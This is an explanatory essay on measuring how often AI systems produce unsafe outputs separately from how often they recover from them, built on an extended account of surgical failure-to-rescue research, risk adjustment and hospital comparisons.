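# Measuring recovery from unsafe AI outputs separately from how often they occur

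## Error rate and recovery rate as two separate measures

An AI system produces an unsafe output when its text or actions break a stated safety rule or cause harm. Developers can make a system safer by reducing the number of unsafe outputs or by catching and repairing more of them, but a single harm rate combines the two. Suppose two systems each run 1,000 tasks. The first produces 40 unsafe outputs and recovers from half of them, while the second produces 25 and recovers from only a fifth. Both end with 20 unrecovered harms, a rate of 2%, but the first mainly needs to produce fewer unsafe outputs and the second mainly needs to recover from more of them. If the first produced only 25 unsafe outputs, or the second recovered from half of its 25, that system would end with 12 or 13 unrecovered harms.

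Surgical researchers faced this problem earlier. In 1992, Silber and colleagues proposed judging hospitals on failure to rescue, the death rate among surgical patients who have a complication (Tokareva and Romano, *Failure to Rescue*, 2025).

### What each term counts

The error rate, E, is the share of tasks in which an error occurs. "Error" here usually means an unsafe output, though several studies of AI systems count mistakes of every kind. The detection rate is the share of errors that the system, or a monitor attached to it, detects. Correction means undoing or stopping the error, whether or not the system finishes its task. Recovery means reaching an acceptable state after the error, by a criterion the evaluator stated in advance. The recovery rate, R, is the share of errors that are followed by recovery. The unrecovered harm rate, U, is the share of all tasks that end with an unrecovered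 error.

In practice, correcting an error is different from recovering from it. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, restarted AI agents (language models that act through tools, for example by changing records) from saved states just after an error. In one environment, a simulated set of personal apps, 84 of the restarted runs passed the task's own test of success, but 40 of those left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place. Scoring recovery by task completion would have counted all 84 as recoveries. In simulated customer service, the model Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of 18 fixable errors when given repair guidance but completed no recoveries. Complete recovery there also required the agent to finish the task, follow the service's policy and tell the user about the error.

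### The identity and its conditions

The three rates fit together in one line:

U = E × (1 − R)

For the two systems above, 4% × 0.5 and 2.5% × 0.8 both give 2%. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers have long used the same formula. Strigini (2012), in *Fault tolerance and resilience*, writes it as (1 − c) × f, where f is the frequency of disturbances and c, the "coverage factor", is the probability that a protective mechanism works when a disturbance occurs.

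Both rates in the formula have to use the same unit. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents working in browsers and desktop applications. Only 727 of the records contained any error, so an affected task had nearly two on average. If E counts tasks, R has to count tasks as well, and a task counts as recovered only when the system has recovered from every error in it. A system that recovers from half its errors, each independently of the others, still leaves at least one error unrepaired in three quarters of the tasks that contain two.

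The identity also holds only if every harm follows a recorded error. This condition failed in *Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality*, a study of 184,214 injured patients in Japan. Of these patients, 12.7% had a complication, and 10.2% of those died. Multiplying these rates gives a death rate of about 1.3% for all patients, but the actual rate was 3.7%. The remaining deaths were among patients with no recorded complication, 2.8% of whom died. An evaluator who misses some unsafe AI outputs will undercount harm in the same way, and should add a separate term for harm in tasks with no recorded unsafe output.

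R itself divides further. If D is the probability that someone or something notices an error, and C the probability of correcting it once noticed, then

R = D × C

provided that correction is all the recovery criterion asks for. A recovery rate of 20% might belong to a system that notices every error and can rarely fix one, or to a system that fixes whatever it notices and notices little. A better monitor would help only in the second case. Some published scores do not allow this distinction. *ExComm* (2026), which presents a method for letting several agents communicate while they work on a problem, has an "Error Recovery Rate" that counts errors both identified and corrected before the final answer. It averaged 38.7% with one family of models and 61.8% with another, and neither number tells a developer which half of the job went wrong. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided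 Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, went the other way. They assumed a perfect detector of harm, so that they could study repair by itself.

The split fails when an error comes right by luck, without anyone noticing it. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that has already established which of two products meets the user's requirements but keeps switching between their pages, learning nothing new. Eventually it picks the right product and moves on, with no sign that it ever diagnosed the loop. Of the 725 errors in their data that the agents recovered from, 172 showed no point of recognition. That is nearly a quarter, and D × C would miss all of them. The full expression adds a second route:

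R = D × C + (1 − D) × L

where L is the share of unnoticed errors that come right anyway. The 172 is probably an upper limit on luck, since the annotators could only mark recognition that left a trace in the record, and a model may notice a mistake without writing anything about it.

### Dividing a change between its two causes

Suppose a developer releases a new version of a system. The error rate falls from 4% to 2%, but the share of errors not recovered rises from 50% to 80%. U improves from 2.0% to 1.6%, which hides the decline in recovery. If recovery had stayed at its old level, U would have fallen to 1.0%.

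How much of the change is attributed to each factor depends on the value at which the other is held fixed. With the other factor at its old value, the drop in errors contributes −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 percentage points and the worse recovery contributes 0.3 × 4 = +1.2. These add up to +0.2, but the true change was −0.4. Using the new values gives different contributions, which also don't add up to the true change. The standard way to make them add up is to hold the other factor at the average of its old and new values.

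| Other factor held at | Fewer errors | Worse recovery | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| its old value | −1.0 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| its new value | −1.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| the average of the two | −1.3 | +0.9 | 0 |

*Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (Das Gupta, 1993), a US Census Bureau manual, sets out this method for any rate that is a product of factors and traces the averaging to a 1955 paper by Kitagawa. She averaged because both factors were changing over the period, so neither the start nor the end was a better standard. Das Gupta also warns that the resulting "effects" need not be causes. In the example, the fall in the recovery rate accounts arithmetically for the +0.9 points of harm, but this does not establish that the new version is worse at repairing any given error.

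The same arithmetic can be applied to hospital data. In *Trends and Variations in the Rates of Hospital Complications*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2014) followed elective surgery at 82 public hospitals in New South Wales. Between 2006 and 2009, recorded complications rose from 13.4 to 15.0 per 1,000 admissions, while failure to rescue fell from 15.3% to 12.8%. Deaths in hospital after a complication fell only slightly, from 2.05 to 1.92 per 1,000 admissions. Averaging splits this change into +0.22 from more complications and −0.35 from better rescue, which largely cancelled out. However, these are crude rates. Patients got older over the study period, and after adjusting for age and other characteristics, Ou and colleagues found no significant trend in complications.

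### Confounding, risk adjustment and error mix

Age is a confounder here, meaning that it differs between the groups being compared and also affects the outcome, so its effect looks like a difference in quality. For example, two bicycle shops promise same-day repairs, and each takes in 100 bicycles. The shop by the station gets 80 punctures and 20 bent frames. It finishes 76 of the punctures and 10 of the frames on time, or 86% overall. The shop by the mountain trail gets 20 punctures and 80 bent frames. It finishes all 20 punctures and 48 of the frames on time, or 68% overall. The trail shop is better at both punctures (100% against 95%) and frames (60% against 50%), but its overall rate is lower because it gets more bent frames, which are harder to repair on time.

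Risk adjustment is the statistical correction for this. The simplest form estimates how each shop would do with the same intake. With half punctures and half frames, the station shop would score 72.5% and the trail shop 80%. Hospital statisticians usually have to account for many characteristics, so they fit a model that predicts each patient's risk from age, illness and type of operation, then compare each hospital's results with the prediction. Both methods can correct only for characteristics that somebody recorded, and it isn't always right to correct for all of those. Tokareva and Romano note that models of failure to rescue mostly leave out patients' socioeconomic circumstances so that unequal care stays visible.

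An AI system's error mix, meaning the kinds and severities of error it faces, corresponds to a hospital's mix of patients. Strigini argues that for computers in general, a coverage factor is meaningful only for a stated mix of faults. The data of Duan and colleagues contain a likely example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 343 errors in 339 attempts at computer tasks and recovered from 65.9% of them. Kimi K2.5 made fewer errors, 271 in 343 attempts, and recovered from 60.9%. This leaves about 35 and 31 unrecovered errors per 100 attempts, so the two models resemble the pair at the start of this section, though these errors are general mistakes and possibly few were unsafe. On the tasks where both models and a third all made errors, Claude recovered from 64.4% and Kimi from 52.7%. The gap is more than twice as large on these shared tasks, which suggests that errors on easier tasks raised Kimi's overall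 rate. The mix can also change within one system over time. If a developer prevents the easily repaired errors first, R will fall even though the system has lost no skill.

### Why keep two scores

The practical argument for separate scores is that they show whether the problem lies in errors or in recovery. *The Perioperative Surgical Home* cites US data from 2005 to 2007 in which death rates after surgery ranged from 3.5% in hospitals with very low mortality to 6.9% in those with very high mortality. The two groups had similar complication rates, but 21.4% of patients with a major complication died in the high-mortality group, against 12.5% in the low-mortality group. Payers and regulators were concentrating on preventing complications, which alone would not have changed that difference.

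Recovery also needs its own measure because prevention will never be complete. Li and colleagues describe an agent that installs a routine software update from the vendor's official server, with a valid signature. Attackers have taken over the server and stolen the signing certificate, and the update adds the machine to a network used for cyberattacks. Every step looks safe to the agent, so it is hard to see which rule about its next action would have prevented the installation. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers are already layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when any one of them fails. It seems odd to build the later safeguards without measuring how well they work.

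Separate scores also make some measurements feasible. Serious errors may be too rare in ordinary use to observe many recoveries, so engineers provoke errors in the laboratory, estimate the coverage factor there, and multiply it by the error frequency found in the field. *SecondChance* supplies the laboratory part of this calculation. Dokme and colleagues state that their dataset does not show how often agents err, so E must come from another source. Strigini cautions that the product is valid only if the same kinds of error occur in the field as in the laboratory.

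A serious objection to scoring recovery at all is that the people affected bear only the final harm. Someone whose money went to the wrong account and never came back gains nothing from learning that the system usually repairs its mistakes. Strigini gives a version of this objection using two computers in a room full of electromagnetic noise. One is heavily shielded and hardly disturbed, while the other is unshielded and falters often but recovers each time. They are equally dependable, and if the unshielded computer sometimes failed to recover, the shielded one would be better despite having shown no ability to recover.

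The objection is right that U has to be reported next to any recovery score. A system that made 200 unsafe outputs in 1,000 tasks and recovered from 85% of them would have a far better recovery rate than either of the systems described at the outset, but would leave 30 people harmed where they left 20. However, U doesn't show why it is high or low, and it predicts little about untested conditions. Strigini answers that the unshielded computer's recovery mechanisms will probably help against disturbances that shielding does not stop, and that how useful this is depends on how likely those disturbances are. On that view, E and R are evidence about what U will be in other conditions, and developers can use them to see where to work on reducing it.

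The objection also depends on the assumption that a recovered error does no harm. Under most criteria, a duplicate payment that an agent refunds two days later counts as recovered, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime.

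## The surgical studies behind failure to rescue

Surgical patients die far more often at some hospitals than at others. A high death rate can result from poor care or from sicker patients. In 1992 Silber and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They asked whether the factors that predict death after an operation also predict complications, and whether they predict death once a complication has occurred.

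The researchers examined 5,972 patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. Each patient had a common planned operation, either removal of the gallbladder or removal of prostate tissue through the urethra. The researchers calculated a death rate, a complication rate and a failure rate, which correspond to U, E and 1 − R in the notation above. The complication rate varied mainly with the patients' characteristics. The failure rate varied more with the hospital's characteristics and less with how ill patients were when they arrived. The death rate varied with both patient and hospital characteristics.

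Silber's group later submitted the measure for endorsement to the National Quality Forum, a US body that reviews measures of health care quality. In the submission, *Failure to Rescue 30-Day Mortality (risk adjusted)*, they name two hospital traits that predicted the failure rate: whether the anesthesiologists were board-certified and whether the hospital had surgeons in training. They infer that whether a patient develops a complication depends largely on age and illness, while survival afterwards depends on how quickly the staff identify the problem and what the hospital can do about it. The measure's name reflects the same inference. Arens (1997), in *Do Practitioner Credentials Help Predict Safety in Anesthesia Practice?*, quotes the 1992 definition, which attributes the failure to the hospital by defining the measure as the chance that it did not save a patient who had a complication.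 A death after a complication therefore counts against the hospital by definition, although Silber's group accept that many of these deaths are not preventable.

Later studies mostly support the inference, with some qualifications. In *Anesthesiologist direction and patient outcomes*, published in 2000, the odds of death after a complication were 10% higher when no anesthesiologist directed the anesthesia care, while the odds of having a complication were the same. But hospital traits tend to occur together. Silber's group found higher odds of death and of failure to rescue among patients of anesthesiologists without board certification. These doctors also tended to work in hospitals with fewer of the features associated with good care, such as a high ratio of nurses to beds, so the hospital may have been the cause.

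Rescue also depends on the patient. Jones, Bottle and Griffiths (2010), in *An assessment of failure to rescue derived from routine NHS data*, found that the failure-to-rescue rate in England was 12 times as high among patients aged 75 and over as among those aged 18 to 39. They concluded that hospitals should not be compared on unadjusted rates. A large effect of age is compatible with the 1992 finding that rescue depends less on the patient than complications do.

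### Two hospitals with the same death rate

The submission to the National Quality Forum includes a thought experiment about which of two hospitals a patient should choose. The hospitals have the same death rate after adjustment for how ill their patients were, but different complication rates.

Suppose two hospitals each operate on 1,000 people and 20 die at each. At the first, 100 patients have a complication, and at the second, 200 do. If every death follows a complication, failure to rescue is 20% at the first hospital and 10% at the second. Silber's group say that which hospital is better depends on where the complications come from, even though the first has fewer. If they come mainly from how sick the patients already were, the second hospital is better, because it has treated a sicker population with no more deaths. If they come from careless surgery, the second hospital has injured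 100 extra people and then saved enough of them to have the same number of deaths as the first.

But both rates in the example are already adjusted for illness, so extra complications can point to sicker patients only if the adjustment missed some of the illness. Silber's group think it usually does, and that complication rates also reflect how thoroughly a hospital codes its diagnoses. If the adjustment and records were perfect, any remaining difference in complications would come from the hospital or from chance, and the argument for choosing the second hospital would fail.

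*Evaluation of the Complication Rate as a Measure of Quality of Care* (Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 1995) tested whether hospitals with few complications also have few deaths. It ranked 57 hospitals by deaths and by complications across 16,673 heart bypass operations, adjusting for how ill patients were on admission. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Hospitals with traits that usually go with good care tended to have more complications than expected, but not more deaths.

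In 1997 Silber's group repeated the exercise with 74,647 general surgery patients at 142 hospitals:

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Deaths and complications | 0.21 |
| Complications and failure to rescue | −0.09 |
| Deaths and failure to rescue | 0.90 |

They advised against judging hospitals on complication rates alone. That advice seems right, but the low correlations don't establish that complications are due to patient characteristics. Patchy recording would also distort the ranking of hospitals by complication rate. A hospital that carefully records minor complications will have a high complication rate and, because patients rarely die of minor complications, a low failure-to-rescue rate. Tokareva and Romano suggest another possibility, that hospitals with many complications get more practice treating them.

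Failure to rescue and the death rate had a correlation of 0.90, partly because deaths are the numerator of both. The two measures ranked these hospitals in nearly the same order, so failure to rescue added little to the ranking itself. It did add information about why a hospital ranked where it did.

### Deaths with no recorded complication

Some patients die without any complication in their records. Silber's group count each of them as a failure to rescue, on the reasoning that people rarely die after planned surgery unless something has gone wrong, so the complication must have happened and gone unrecorded. The patient is added to both the top and the bottom of the fraction:

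failure rate = (deaths after a recorded complication + deaths without one) ÷ (patients with a recorded complication + deaths without one)

Without this rule, a hospital can improve its score by keeping poor records. The hospital above, with 100 complications and 20 deaths, has a true failure rate of 20%.

| What the hospital fails to record | Rate if unexplained deaths are left out | Rate under Silber's rule |
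|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| The complications of 10 patients who died | 11% | 20% |
| The complications of 40 patients who survived | 33% | 33% |

In the second row, leaving out unexplained deaths nearly halves the rate, and the rule fully corrects this. The rule doesn't change the third row, where the hospital looks worse than it is because its records omit complications that patients survived. Under the rule, missing records can only worsen a hospital's score. Recording trivial complications can still improve it, since each one adds a survivor to the denominator.

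*Failure to rescue patients after emergency laparotomy for large bowel perforation* analyzed 6,413 patients. Of the 3,533 with a recorded complication, 857 died, a failure-to-rescue rate of 24.3%. Another 172 patients died with no complication on record. Counting them as having had one, as Silber's rule does, would raise the rate to 27.8%.

The unexplained deaths have to be added to the denominator as well as the numerator. Jones and colleagues tested a version for England that added them only to the numerator. Across 66 million surgical admissions, the rate was 9.1% without these deaths and 17.7% with them in the numerator only. Adding them to both gives 16.3%. They acknowledge that their version is inaccurate and exaggerates the rate at hospitals with poor records. The 9.1% figure is much lower than the other two because Jones and colleagues counted only a short list of complications, and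 almost half of the patients who died had none of them.

The rule is safest when it reclassifies few deaths. In the US Medicare data on general surgery that Silber's group submitted, 95% of the patients who died had a recorded complication, so the rule reclassified only one death in 20. Many trauma patients, however, die of the injury itself. Holena, Kaufman and colleagues (2017), in *A Metric of Our Own*, studied 89,780 trauma patients in Pennsylvania. Of the 3,889 who died, only 28% had a recorded complication first. Leaving out the other deaths gave a failure rate of 11.2%, while counting them all gave about 31%. Most of the deaths in the second figure are therefore included on the assumption that a complication came first, which is often false in trauma. The rule thus penalizes the hospitals that receive the most badly injured people.

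Holena and colleagues proposed a compromise. They used a statistical model to estimate each patient's chance of dying from characteristics such as age and injury severity. Deaths without a recorded complication counted as failures unless the model put that chance above 50%. This gave a rate of 21.4%. They also tested how consistently each version ranked hospitals by randomly splitting each hospital's patients in half and comparing the two rankings. The correlation was 0.27 when deaths without a recorded complication were left out, 0.59 with the compromise and 0.69 when all of them were counted.

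Silber's original rule is the most consistent, but a measure can be consistent because it keeps measuring the wrong thing. If one hospital always receives the worst injuries, both halves of its patients will include many deaths that nobody could have prevented. Holena and colleagues preferred the compromise for this reason, though they admit that the 50% cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

### Why fewer patients can give a clearer comparison

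Silber's group argue that the failure-to-rescue rate can distinguish two hospitals more easily than the death rate can, even though it uses data only from patients who had a complication. They call one measure more powerful than another if it shows a statistically significant difference between two hospitals where the other does not. They state that when two hospitals have the same complication rate, the failure-to-rescue rate is always at least as powerful as the death rate.

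For example, two hospitals each operate on 1,000 patients and each have 200 complications. Twenty-five patients die at the first hospital and 40 die at the second.

| | First hospital | Second hospital | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.89 |
| Failure rate | 12.5% | 20.0% | 2.03 |

The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, so the difference between the hospitals' failure rates is significant, while the difference between their death rates falls just short. The difference in failure rates is five times as large because the denominator is a fifth of the size, but its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is only about 4.7 times as large.

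The general result follows from the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If A is the shared complication rate and F the average failure rate of the two hospitals, the average death rate is A × F, and

(test statistic for failure rates) ÷ (test statistic for death rates) = √[(1 − A × F) ÷ (1 − F)]

A can't be more than 1, so A × F can't be more than F, and the ratio is never below 1. This requires both rates to have the same deaths in the numerator, which Silber's rule ensures. The gain is modest, at about 7% in the example, which is equivalent to having about 15% more patients. It shrinks towards zero as deaths after complications become rare.

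When complication rates differ, the guarantee still holds if the hospital with the higher failure rate has no more complications than the other and at least as high a death rate. Its lower complication rate then brings its death rate closer to the other hospital's, which hides part of the difference in rescue. If the hospital that is worse at rescue also has more complications, the death rate may be the more powerful measure. For example, one hospital might have 300 complications and 48 deaths among 1,000 patients, and another 200 complications and 24 deaths among 1,000. The difference in death rates (4.8% and 2.4%) is statistically significant, but the difference in failure rates (16% and 12%) is not.

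### Good and bad hospitals compared

The size of the difference in complication rates between good and bad hospitals therefore matters for the statistics as well as the interpretation. Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick (2009), in *Variation in hospital mortality associated with inpatient surgery*, studied this in 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery in the United States. They ranked hospitals by risk-adjusted death rate and divided them into five groups. The earlier US comparison of high-mortality and low-mortality hospitals comes from this study. Complications of any severity were slightly more common in the hospitals with the lowest mortality (26.9%) than in those with the highest (24.6%). No individual complication differed significantly in frequency across the five groups.

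The same researchers found a similar pattern among Medicare patients who had one of six major operations in 2005 or 2006: removal of the pancreas or the esophagus, repair of an aneurysm in the abdominal aorta, heart bypass, or replacement of the aortic or mitral valve. *The Perioperative Surgical Home* cites both studies as part of a growing consensus that differences in surgical mortality come partly from failure to rescue.

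*Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality*, the Japanese study, found instead that hospitals with high mortality had both more complications and more deaths after them. It compared 40 hospitals with high mortality and 39 with low mortality, after adjusting for age, injuries and vital signs, and included only patients who had survived their first 48 hours in the hospital. Patients at the high-mortality hospitals were, if anything, slightly less badly injured.

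| Lowest-mortality against highest-mortality hospitals | Complications | Deaths after a complication | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and vascular surgery, US (major complications) | 16.2% v 18.2% | 12.5% v 21.4% | 3.5% v 6.9% |
| Six major operations, US Medicare | 32.7% v 36.4% | 6.8% v 16.7% | 3.0% v 8.0% |
| Trauma, Japan | 11.2% v 14.2% | 7.4% v 13.6% | 2.5% v 5.1% |

The rows can't be compared with each other because each study used its own list of complications. Researchers have never agreed on a standard list. *Failure-to-rescue in surgical practice* (2026) cites a count of 131 different complications across 295 studies.

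The averaging method described earlier can split the gap in deaths within each row. In the Medicare study, the worst hospitals had 5.0 more deaths per 100 patients than the best. Worse rescue accounts for 3.4 of these and more complications for 0.4. The product of the two rates doesn't capture the remaining 1.1 or so, presumably because these patients died with no recorded complication, though differences in risk adjustment could also contribute.

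In Japan the gap was 2.5 deaths per 100 patients. Worse rescue still accounted for more of it (0.8) than more frequent complications did (0.3). Over half of the gap (1.4) came from patients with no recorded complication. Some of them probably died of their injuries and others of unrecorded complications, and the two groups can't be separated in the data. The study therefore weakens the claim that good and bad hospitals have similar complication rates, but it is less clear evidence against the importance of rescue.

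The Japanese researchers attribute the difference from planned surgery to the patients and their treatment. Trauma patients are mostly emergencies, many never have an operation, and their complications differ. Recording errors may also have contributed. Among the 128 hospitals with at least 20 complicated cases, failure to rescue and the complication rate tracked overall mortality about equally closely. When the researchers included hospitals with fewer cases, the relationship between failure to rescue and mortality almost disappeared. They suspect that some hospitals had missed or misreported complications. Small numbers could also weaken the relationship, since a single death among five patients with recorded complications gives a failure rate of 20%.

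In all three comparisons, the researchers sorted hospitals by deaths and then looked for what differed between the groups, which exaggerates differences in rescue more than differences in complications. If a hospital has several extra deaths by chance one year among patients who already had complications, it moves towards the worst group. Its failure rate rises while its complication rate stays the same, even if its care is no worse than anyone else's. Large groups of patients limit this effect, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a failure rate more than twice as high, but the true gaps are probably somewhat smaller than the published ones. A cleaner test would sort hospitals by one year's deaths and compare their rescue rates in the next.

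### Recognize, relay, react

These comparisons don't show what the worse hospitals do wrong after a complication. Tokareva and Romano describe three stages at which rescue can fail, which a 2022 review of the research called the "3 Rs". Staff may fail to recognize the complication, relay the information to someone who can act on it, or react in time with the right treatment.

One example is a woman with no other known illness who has her uterus removed. Two days later she has trouble breathing and her heart is racing. These are signs of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has traveled to the lungs. The staff's first error is failing to recognize them. As a result, they don't order the right tests, treatment starts late, and she dies.

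According to *The Perioperative Surgical Home*, serious events on general wards usually follow hours of measurable physical decline, so staff often have time to intervene. Hospitals try to use that time by employing more and better-trained nurses, monitoring vital signs with early warning systems, and having rapid response teams that any ward can call. To relay concerns, staff follow fixed escalation protocols and hand over information in a standard format: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. To prepare to react, they agree on response times based on how ill the patient is and rehearse emergencies in simulations.

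The formula R = D × C covers noticing an error and correcting it, but omits the stage between them, relaying the problem to someone who can fix it. The formula works when the person who notices a problem can also fix it. On a ward, a nurse may recognize an embolism but need a doctor to order the scan. The chance of rescue is therefore better written as the product of the probabilities of noticing, relaying and correcting, each conditional on the stage before. If each is 90%, the patient gets the right response only 73% of the time.

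A failure rate doesn't show which stage went wrong. The woman's death would count once whether a nurse overlooked her breathing, the doctor on call never got the message, or the scan came too late. Somebody has to read the case notes to find out. Jones and colleagues recommended such an audit in England to check whether the deaths their measure picked out were failures to rescue at all.

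## Comparing hospitals on failure to rescue

A high failure-to-rescue rate can come from poor care, but also from sicker patients, incomplete records or chance. Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek (2026), in *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery*, tried to separate these causes for hospitals across Switzerland.

### How the Swiss study compared hospitals

The researchers began with 2.4 million patients who had an eligible operation between 2019 and 2023. They counted complications using a US definition, Patient Safety Indicator 04 (PSI 04), which covers five groups of serious but treatable complications. In total, 41,506 patients had at least one of these, and 7,310 of them (17.6%) died in the hospital. The death rate differed widely between complications:

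| Complication | Patients | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in a deep vein or the lungs | 6,168 | 5.0% |
| Bleeding or acute ulcer in the digestive tract | 3,656 | 8.5% |
| Pneumonia | 15,569 | 14.1% |
| Sepsis | 3,141 | 24.3% |
| Shock or cardiac arrest | 12,972 | 28.8% |

The comparison between hospitals therefore has to adjust for the type of complication.

The researchers set aside 82 hospitals that had fewer than 100 of these patients over the five years. The other 61 treated 95% of the patients and had an overall failure rate of 18.1%. For these hospitals, the researchers fitted a model of each patient's odds of death, meaning the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving:

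log(odds of death) = patient's risk + effect of the year + effect of the hospital

The patient's risk depends on age, sex, private insurance, other illnesses, the type of complication, and the kinds of disease and operation. It also depends on whether the admission was an emergency and whether the patient came from another hospital. The odds of death were six times as high for patients over 85 as for those under 45.

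Adjusting for the type of complication makes the comparison fairer, but it may also hide poor care. If staff overlook a patient's pneumonia until she goes into shock, the model may class her as a shock patient and assign her a much higher risk of death, so the delay counts less against the hospital. Adjusting for insurance can cause a similar problem. Privately insured patients had 16% lower odds of death, and the adjustment can hide any part of that gap that comes from unequal care.

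The model includes each hospital's effect as a random effect. This means it assumes that the true effects of hospitals follow a bell curve around the national average, and it estimates the width of that curve from the data. An extreme result at a small hospital is more likely to be luck than the same result at a large one, so the model pulls the small hospital's estimate further towards the average. The share of a hospital's deviation that remains is roughly

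V ÷ (V + S)

where V is the variance of the true hospital effects, 0.11 in this study, and S is the variance that chance adds to the hospital's own result. With an average failure rate of 18%, S is about 1 ÷ (0.15 × number of patients). For a hospital with an ordinary mix of patients and an observed failure rate of 28%, this gives:

| Patients with a complication | Share of the deviation kept | Estimated failure rate |
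|---|---|---|
| 100 (the smallest hospitals included) | 62% | 24% |
| 278 (the median hospital) | 82% | 26% |
| 3,080 (the largest hospital) | 98% | 28% |

This keeps a small hospital from getting a poor rating because of a few deaths due to chance, but it also makes a bad small hospital look closer to average than it is.

Finally, the researchers used the model to calculate predicted and expected deaths for each hospital. Predicted deaths include the hospital's own effect, while expected deaths are the model's estimate for the same patients at an average hospital. The researchers divided predicted by expected deaths and multiplied the ratio by the national rate of 18.1% to get a risk-standardized rate. A hospital with 60 predicted and 50 expected deaths, for example, has a ratio of 1.2 and a standardized rate of 1.2 × 18.1%, or 21.7%.

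### Which hospitals stood out

The researchers called a hospital better or worse than expected if the 95% confidence interval around its standardized rate excluded the national rate. By this test, 5 hospitals were better, 14 were worse and 42 were as expected. In a second comparison, they used observed deaths instead of predicted deaths, which avoids the pull towards the average, and set the limits for an unusual result differently. By this method, 14 hospitals were better and 17 were worse.

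The verdicts also depended on the model. Besides their main model, the researchers tried a simpler one without hospital effects and a larger one that included each hospital's type and surgical volume. Only 32 of the 61 hospitals got the same verdict from all three. The hospitals' standardized rates agreed much more closely across models, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.95, so many hospitals probably lie close to the line between "as expected" and another verdict.

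Adding a hospital's size to the model also means comparing big hospitals with other big hospitals. If big hospitals as a group are worse at rescue, their results will then look normal. In Switzerland, patients with complications were more likely to die at hospitals that did more surgery. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had generally found the opposite.

Large hospitals may take the hardest cases from elsewhere, but the researchers conclude that transferred patients do not directly explain these hospitals' poor results. Among patients transferred from another hospital, 28.5% died, compared with 16.2% of the rest. The model adjusts for transfer status, but hospitals that received more transfers still had worse results than it predicted (correlation 0.52). When the researchers left out transferred patients, standardized rates changed by 1.9 percentage points on average,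 but hospitals stayed in nearly the same order (correlation 0.99). They suggest that receiving many transfers may be a sign of strained resources or complicated coordination.

However, a hospital that receives difficult transfers probably also admits difficult cases directly, and those patients stayed in the analysis. Unmeasured illness therefore remains a plausible explanation, even though the model's predicted death rates closely matched the actual rates nationally. If one hospital's patients are sicker in ways that nobody recorded, the model attributes their extra deaths to the hospital and still fits the national data.

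### Why a small share of variance can mean a threefold range

After adjustment, the odds of death at the worst hospital were 3.1 times the odds at the best, but differences between hospitals accounted for only 3.4% of the variance in deaths. These figures are compatible because both depend on the width of the bell curve of hospital effects.

The curve's variance of 0.11 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.33 on the log scale, so a hospital one standard deviation worse than average has about 1.4 times the average odds of death. The best hospital had 0.56 times the average odds and the worst had 1.75 times, both less than two standard deviations from the average. In a group of 61 hospitals, some will normally be at least that far from the average, so a threefold range can occur without any hospital being unusual.

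The share of variance compares the same 0.11 with the total:

0.11 ÷ (0.11 + 3.29) ≈ 3%

The published 3.4% presumably comes from the unrounded variance. The 3.29 (π² ÷ 3) represents everything else that separates patients who die from patients who survive, after the model accounts for their recorded differences. It is a constant in this type of model rather than a measurement from Swiss hospitals, so the 3.4% is just the 0.11 expressed another way.

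An extreme case shows why the share is small even when hospitals differ a great deal. A patient of average risk with a complication would have an 11% chance of dying at the best Swiss hospital and a 28% chance at the worst. If half of these patients went to each hospital, and deaths were scored 1 and survivals 0, the choice of hospital would account for less than 5% of the variance in scores. Most patients would survive at either hospital, so knowing which one a patient went to does little to predict whether that patient lived. But for every 100 patients, 17 more would die at the worst hospital than at the best.

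The number of deaths is a better measure of what is at stake. Schwappach and colleagues estimate that there were 1,045 more deaths over the five years than average hospitals would have had, or 14.7% of the total. Two hospitals accounted for 39% of the excess. The estimate attributes each hospital's whole effect to its care, so it is too high if some of that effect comes from sicker patients or differences in records.

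To investigate why hospitals differ, Sheetz, Dimick and Ghaferi (2016) studied 1.9 million Medicare patients who had one of six high-risk operations between 2007 and 2010. Failure-to-rescue rates varied up to 11-fold between hospitals with very high and very low mortality. Teaching hospitals did better at rescue, as did hospitals with advanced technology, more nurses per patient or more than 20 intensive care beds. The largest effect had an odds ratio of 1.62.

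Together with patients' characteristics, these traits explained between 12% and 57% of the differences between hospitals, depending on the operation. These percentages can't be compared with the Swiss 3.4%, which is the size of the differences between hospitals relative to all variation in deaths. Sheetz and colleagues suggest that much of the unexplained part may come from things like a hospital's culture and attitude to safety, but unrecorded illness could contribute too.

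Even the effect of a simple trait, such as teaching status, can depend on what else is adjusted for. In *Hospital Teaching Status and Patients' Outcomes After Colon Cancer Surgery*, a Dutch study, rates of failure to rescue did not differ significantly between teaching and general hospitals. After further adjusting for how many operations each hospital did, the odds of failure to rescue were 37% lower at teaching hospitals.

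### Recording bias

Hospitals also differ in how many of their complications they notice and record. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients with serious complications, and 20 die at each. The second hospital also scans every patient's legs and finds small clots in 100 other patients, all of whom survive and would never have had symptoms from the clots. Its failure-to-rescue rate is 10%, compared with 20% at the first hospital, although the same number of patients died at both.

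Adjusting for the type of complication removes part of this advantage. If 5% of patients with clots normally die, as in Switzerland, the extra cases raise the second hospital's expected deaths from 20 to 25, so its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.8 instead of 1. The rest of the advantage remains because the adjustment gives these harmless clots the same expected death rate as clots that other hospitals find only when a patient falls ill. Similarly, an AI developer whose monitor logs many trivial errors would get a better recovery rate.

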